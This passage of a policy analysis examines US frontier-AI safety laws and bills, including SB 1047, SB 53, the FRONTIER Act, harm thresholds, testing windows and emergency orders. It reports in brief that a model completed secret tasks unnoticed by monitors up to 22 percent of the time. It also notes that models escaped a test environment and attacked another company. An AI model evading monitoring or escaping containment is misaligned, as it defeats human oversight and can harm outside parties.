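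Readers of these summaries mostly have to trust the developer. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a staff member. It also used one source it could not disclose, and said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy.

The federal government can test models itself only if the company agrees. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already had voluntary agreements to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) when President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before their wider release (Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Roll Call's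 *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes these as reviews by federal cybersecurity agencies, so they may add little to what the government knows about biological risk.

An earlier plan had provided for 90 days. The order expressly does not authorise any requirement for a licence or other permission to release a model. Mondaq suggests that reviews may become close to compulsory in practice, since a company that declines could be suspected of posing a national security risk. That pressure may lead companies to submit their models for testing, but it doesn't give the public a right to see the results or oblige developers to act on them.

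Thirty days include roughly 20 working days, about twice as many as METR had with Mythos 5.1. That should be enough for many computer-based tests, but not for a trial like Active Site's, which took eight weeks in the laboratory alone. Testers who want that kind of evidence will have to start before the model is finished or rely on results from an older model.

### From test scores to 50 casualties

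None of these results includes a number of casualties or a sum of money. The table compares the main thresholds with the parts of SB 53's definition that they most resemble.

| Threshold or test | Latest published result | Closest part of SB 53's definition | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | Treated as reached by Mythos 5.1 | Expert-level help with a weapon | How many people would try, how many would succeed and how many would be hurt |
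| Anthropic's CB-2 | Not reached by Mythos 5.2 | The same | The same |
| Anthropic's upper cyber tier | Not reached by Mythos 5.1 | Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | How much damage an attack would do |
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Reached by Astra | The same | The same |
| Secret tasks under monitoring | Up to 22 percent unnoticed for Mythos 5.1 | Model evading control | Whether the model would try, and what would follow |
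| Anthropic's automated research threshold | Not reached by Mythos 5.2, though Mowshowitz disagrees | None | – |

Companies that do attach numbers to their thresholds don't have to use the numbers in the law. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That dollar figure is more than a hundred times California's. A model could fall below a threshold based on OpenAI's definition and still be able to cause $2 billion in damage through a cyberattack.

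Researchers could not close this gap simply by running bigger trials. In the earlier example with invented probabilities, a new model raised an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. A standard formula gives the number of people a trial would need in each group:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances without and with the model. The constant gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The trial would need about 2,900 people per group, nearly 40 times the size of each group in the Active Site trial, and each person would have to attempt the whole dangerous task.

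Researchers therefore test safer and easier parts of the task, where more people succeed, and then have to infer how much a model would help with the whole task, which is not straightforward. If a model made each of three independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would make success at all three 2.7 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated an increase of only 1.3 times for their three core tasks, perhaps because the people who struggled with one task also struggled with the others. And if a real attack needs a further step that the model can't help with, such as obtaining a restricted material, even a large improvement on the other steps may not matter.

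The missing casualty figure is not a serious problem for contagious pathogens, because they could hurt far more than 50 people. Evidence that a model helps with the difficult steps is enough to justify precautions. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the target, how fast its owner responds and whether the flaw is already fixed, so two models with the same ExploitBench score could pose very different risks. A developer could make its summary more useful by stating which of the law's harms each test concerns, what it assumes about the attackers and the damage, and what score would have changed its decision.

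## What a developer must do with the result

Anthropic's tests in May 2025 found signs that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but could neither confirm this nor rule it out. After a result like that, SB 1047 would have banned releasing the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable. The state laws that followed mostly require the developer to keep the commitments in its own published plan. The federal proposals fall between the two.

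### From "reasonably exclude" to "reasonable care"

Legislators changed SB 1047's standard for unsure developers twice in six months. The February 2024 text required a developer to take the full set of precautions unless it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. Doubt alone triggered this requirement, so a company in Anthropic's position would have had to add safeguards.

By the summer, the developer's protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. Accountants use "reasonable assurance" to mean a high but not absolute level of confidence. An unsure developer could have released its model only with safeguards that made it confident about the outcome.

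The August amendments replaced this with "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's conduct. A company meets the standard if it investigates a danger properly and takes the precautions a careful company would take, even if it is still unsure or turns out to be wrong.

American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A careful person takes a precaution if:

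cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. At $13 million per life, the harm comes to $1.3 trillion and the expected loss to $130 million. A filter that halves the chance cuts the expected loss by $65 million, so a careful developer adds it if it costs $10 million.

Nobody can measure the 1 in 10,000 chance, so a court would have looked mainly at what the developer did. In a case of doubt, the rigour of the developer's investigation would probably have mattered most among the considerations SB 1047 listed. A company that stopped testing at the first ambiguous result would have looked worse than one that ran a larger trial.

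### The release ban and its penalties

The California Legislature's final text banned the release or ordinary use of a covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The ban itself did not mention care, so under a literal reading, a developer could have tested diligently, missed a danger and still broken the law. A court would probably have judged the risk by what a careful developer could have known at the time, which would have made the ban close to a requirement to take care.

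The developer made the judgement itself and did not need an official's approval to release. Within 30 days, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement for the Attorney General giving the outcome of the assessment and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough.

Some legislators have wanted developers to get approval before putting advanced AI systems on the market. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would keep these systems out of interstate commerce until they met safety criteria under a testing programme run by the Department of Energy.

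For a first violation, SB 1047 capped its main fine at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and for later violations at 30 percent. For the earlier example of a $139 million run, the maximum would have been $13.9 million for the first violation and $41.7 million for each later one.

These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that merely filed its paperwork late faced a court order but no fine. The fine also did not depend on the size of the harm. If a cyberattack did $500 million in damage, a $13.9 million fine would be less than 3 percent of the loss, so the Attorney General's power to seek damages, including punitive damages, would have mattered more.

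### What the enacted laws require

New York came closest to enacting a ban. Under the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, a large developer could not have released a frontier model when the release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The March 2026 amendment removed the ban nine months before the law was due to take effect.

Under SB 53, a developer's own framework determines what it must do after a worrying result. A large developer must publish its framework and follow it. If the framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of ability, releasing one breaks the law, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is about 0.7 percent of the cost of the $139 million training run.

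But the developer can change its framework. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that companies must review their frameworks every year and may revise them at other times. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore get a bad result, raise its threshold, release the model and justify the change afterwards. Critics would notice, and the justification might embarrass the company, but the law doesn't require it to convince anyone.

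Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028. The auditors will check whether a developer complied with the act and with its own framework. This should catch a company that skips tests it promised to run, but a company with a lax framework can still pass.

### What the definition of harm does in each kind of law

When a law bans releases, its definition of harm determines which releases are illegal. Someone has to decide whether a particular model poses enough risk of that harm at a given time. No test predicts how many casualties a model would cause, so experts hired by the developer and the state could reach opposite answers. A gap in the definition is also serious because it makes a dangerous release legal.

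In a disclosure law, the definition of critical harm mostly sets the topics a developer must write about. The developer sets its own thresholds, such as Anthropic's CB-1, and the state then holds it to them. A definition that is a little too broad adds a few unnecessary pages to what the developer writes. The public learns less than it should if the definition is too narrow, but the developer can still take precautions.

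A ban needs a precise definition more than a disclosure law does, but California's legislators defined harm more precisely in the disclosure law. SB 1047 never defined "mass casualties", the term its ban relied on, while SB 53, which mostly requires paperwork, sets its casualty threshold at more than 50 people.

### The FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits

The FRONTIER Act would keep SB 53's system of published frameworks and add two kinds of outside review. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

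Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, mitigation is good enough if it makes a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the probability and size of both. This test is more lenient than reasonable care. In the example above, the expected loss was $130 million, so a model with benefits worth $1 billion would pass without the $10 million filter, although a careful developer would have added it.

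The test also becomes easier to pass as models become more useful. A model with $200 billion in benefits would pass even with a 15 percent chance of the attack that kills 100,000 people, because the expected loss would be only $195 billion. Verifiers are unlikely to approve such a model, and the bill doesn't require anyone to value lives in dollars. But the bill doesn't require a developer to take every worthwhile precaution. Much of the risk also falls on people other than the developer's customers, who receive most of the benefits.

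A verifier would report at least every six months. If it recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that was adequate. The bill does not list refusing to make the changes among the violations that carry a fine. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is required, so this gap may be temporary.

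Verifiers would have some reason to be strict, since they could lose their licences if models they had cleared fell short of the standard. But they would be almost immune from lawsuits, because a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

| Law or bill | Who decides whether the model is too dangerous | What the developer must then do | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
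| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | The developer, then a court if the state sued | Withhold the model and not put it to ordinary use | Yearly, on compliance |
| SB 53 and New York's 2026 law | The developer, using its own thresholds | Whatever its framework says | None |
| Illinois | The developer, using its own thresholds | Whatever its framework says | Yearly from 2028, on compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | The developer and a licensed verifier; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Respond to the verifier; obey any emergency order | Yearly on compliance, and at least every six months on adequacy |

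### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are the closest it comes to a ban. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. It would last at most 45 days, during which the company could demand a hearing where the Secretary had to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Courts could hear constitutional challenges at any time but could not otherwise review the order until it became final. A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully defied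 one could go to prison for up to ten years.

Unlike the rest of the bill, this part deals directly with altered models. An order would normally apply to any model made by changing the original's weights, and to any model later trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs. Because there is no minimum compute or cost, an order could apply to a copy whose refusals someone had removed for $50, and to distilled models that the state laws don't cover.

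But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. It would not bind someone who had independently downloaded and altered the weights. For an open-weight model, the Secretary could stop further releases by the developer but not most use of the copies already in circulation.

The section would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is narrower than the exclusivity clause reported in Anthropic's October draft. Officials could still use any powers they had under other laws to address smaller risks.

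The clause could conflict with another House bill. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a proposal by Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act. If Congress passed both bills as written, the two departments might go to court over which of them could act.

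### Federal plans and state law

The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws that specifically regulated the development of AI models. Roll Call reports that these laws included a California requirement that developers summarise their training data, which has little to do with catastrophes. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the override.

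They did so in July. According to Lori Trahan's office, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June version. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The override is narrower than June's three-year version but has no expiry date.

Those three areas cover nearly everything in SB 53, New York's law and the Illinois act. They don't clearly cover a release ban, because a ban is not disclosure, an audit or a report. A state might therefore lose its transparency law but still be free to pass something like SB 1047's ban. The sponsors almost certainly didn't intend that, and developers would challenge such a ban.

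The House plans of November 2026 would leave states more room to make their own rules. Trahan's plan, according to its new summary, would let state laws stand if they are more protective. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published the same day by Sara Jacobs's office, outlines a SAFE AI Act with safety frameworks, incident reporting, fines and emergency powers. Jacobs, a California Democrat, described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Her cosponsor Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would leave room for her own state's safeguards. The White House had helped to defeat Utah's bill nine months earlier. The three sponsors were still collecting advice on the text.

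The design duty that senators were negotiating in September would require more than disclosure and resembles SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. No text has been published, so its effect on state law is uncertain. In a letter that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to have the government set binding standards, require independent audits and let states go further.

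Under Anthropic's draft, courts would enforce blocks on release. After criticism of the draft's threshold in October, the company said it would revise the draft.

### The dispute over disclosure

The best argument for disclosure is that legislators don't yet know what to require. If a 2024 California law had banned models that beat the average expert on a virology test, it would now ban the leading models. Yet the Active Site trial suggests that such scores are a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory. Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence needed for better rules. The companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives the state some means of checking their claims.

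This is a good argument against detailed rules, but a weaker one against a general duty. A duty of "reasonable care" doesn't go out of date when a benchmark does, because courts can consider new knowledge and better industry practice. There is also less reason to wait for evidence than there was in 2024, now that models have escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

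Disclosure laws also have a political advantage over bans, which give no protection if a governor vetoes them. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. But such laws change the behaviour of careful companies very little, and their main value is in stopping those companies from quietly becoming less careful.

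Critics object that developers set the thresholds and then report whether they have met them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying it "does a little, not enough".

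Audits would help, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for them exists yet, so the government should do them first and hand the work over gradually. The field is small. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one author has since joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act partly allows for the shortage of auditors by giving very large developers at least a year after the first suitable verifier gets its licence.

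The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with High cyber ability. OpenAI said it had complied. It called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was only about what the framework meant, which OpenAI had written and could rewrite, and did not involve the law's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

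California's Attorney General does not appear to have brought any public case under SB 53. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the state must produce yearly reports from 1 January 2027 on safety incidents and on what whistleblowers have told it. Both will contain only anonymised totals, so readers may learn the number of incidents but not which companies' models were involved.
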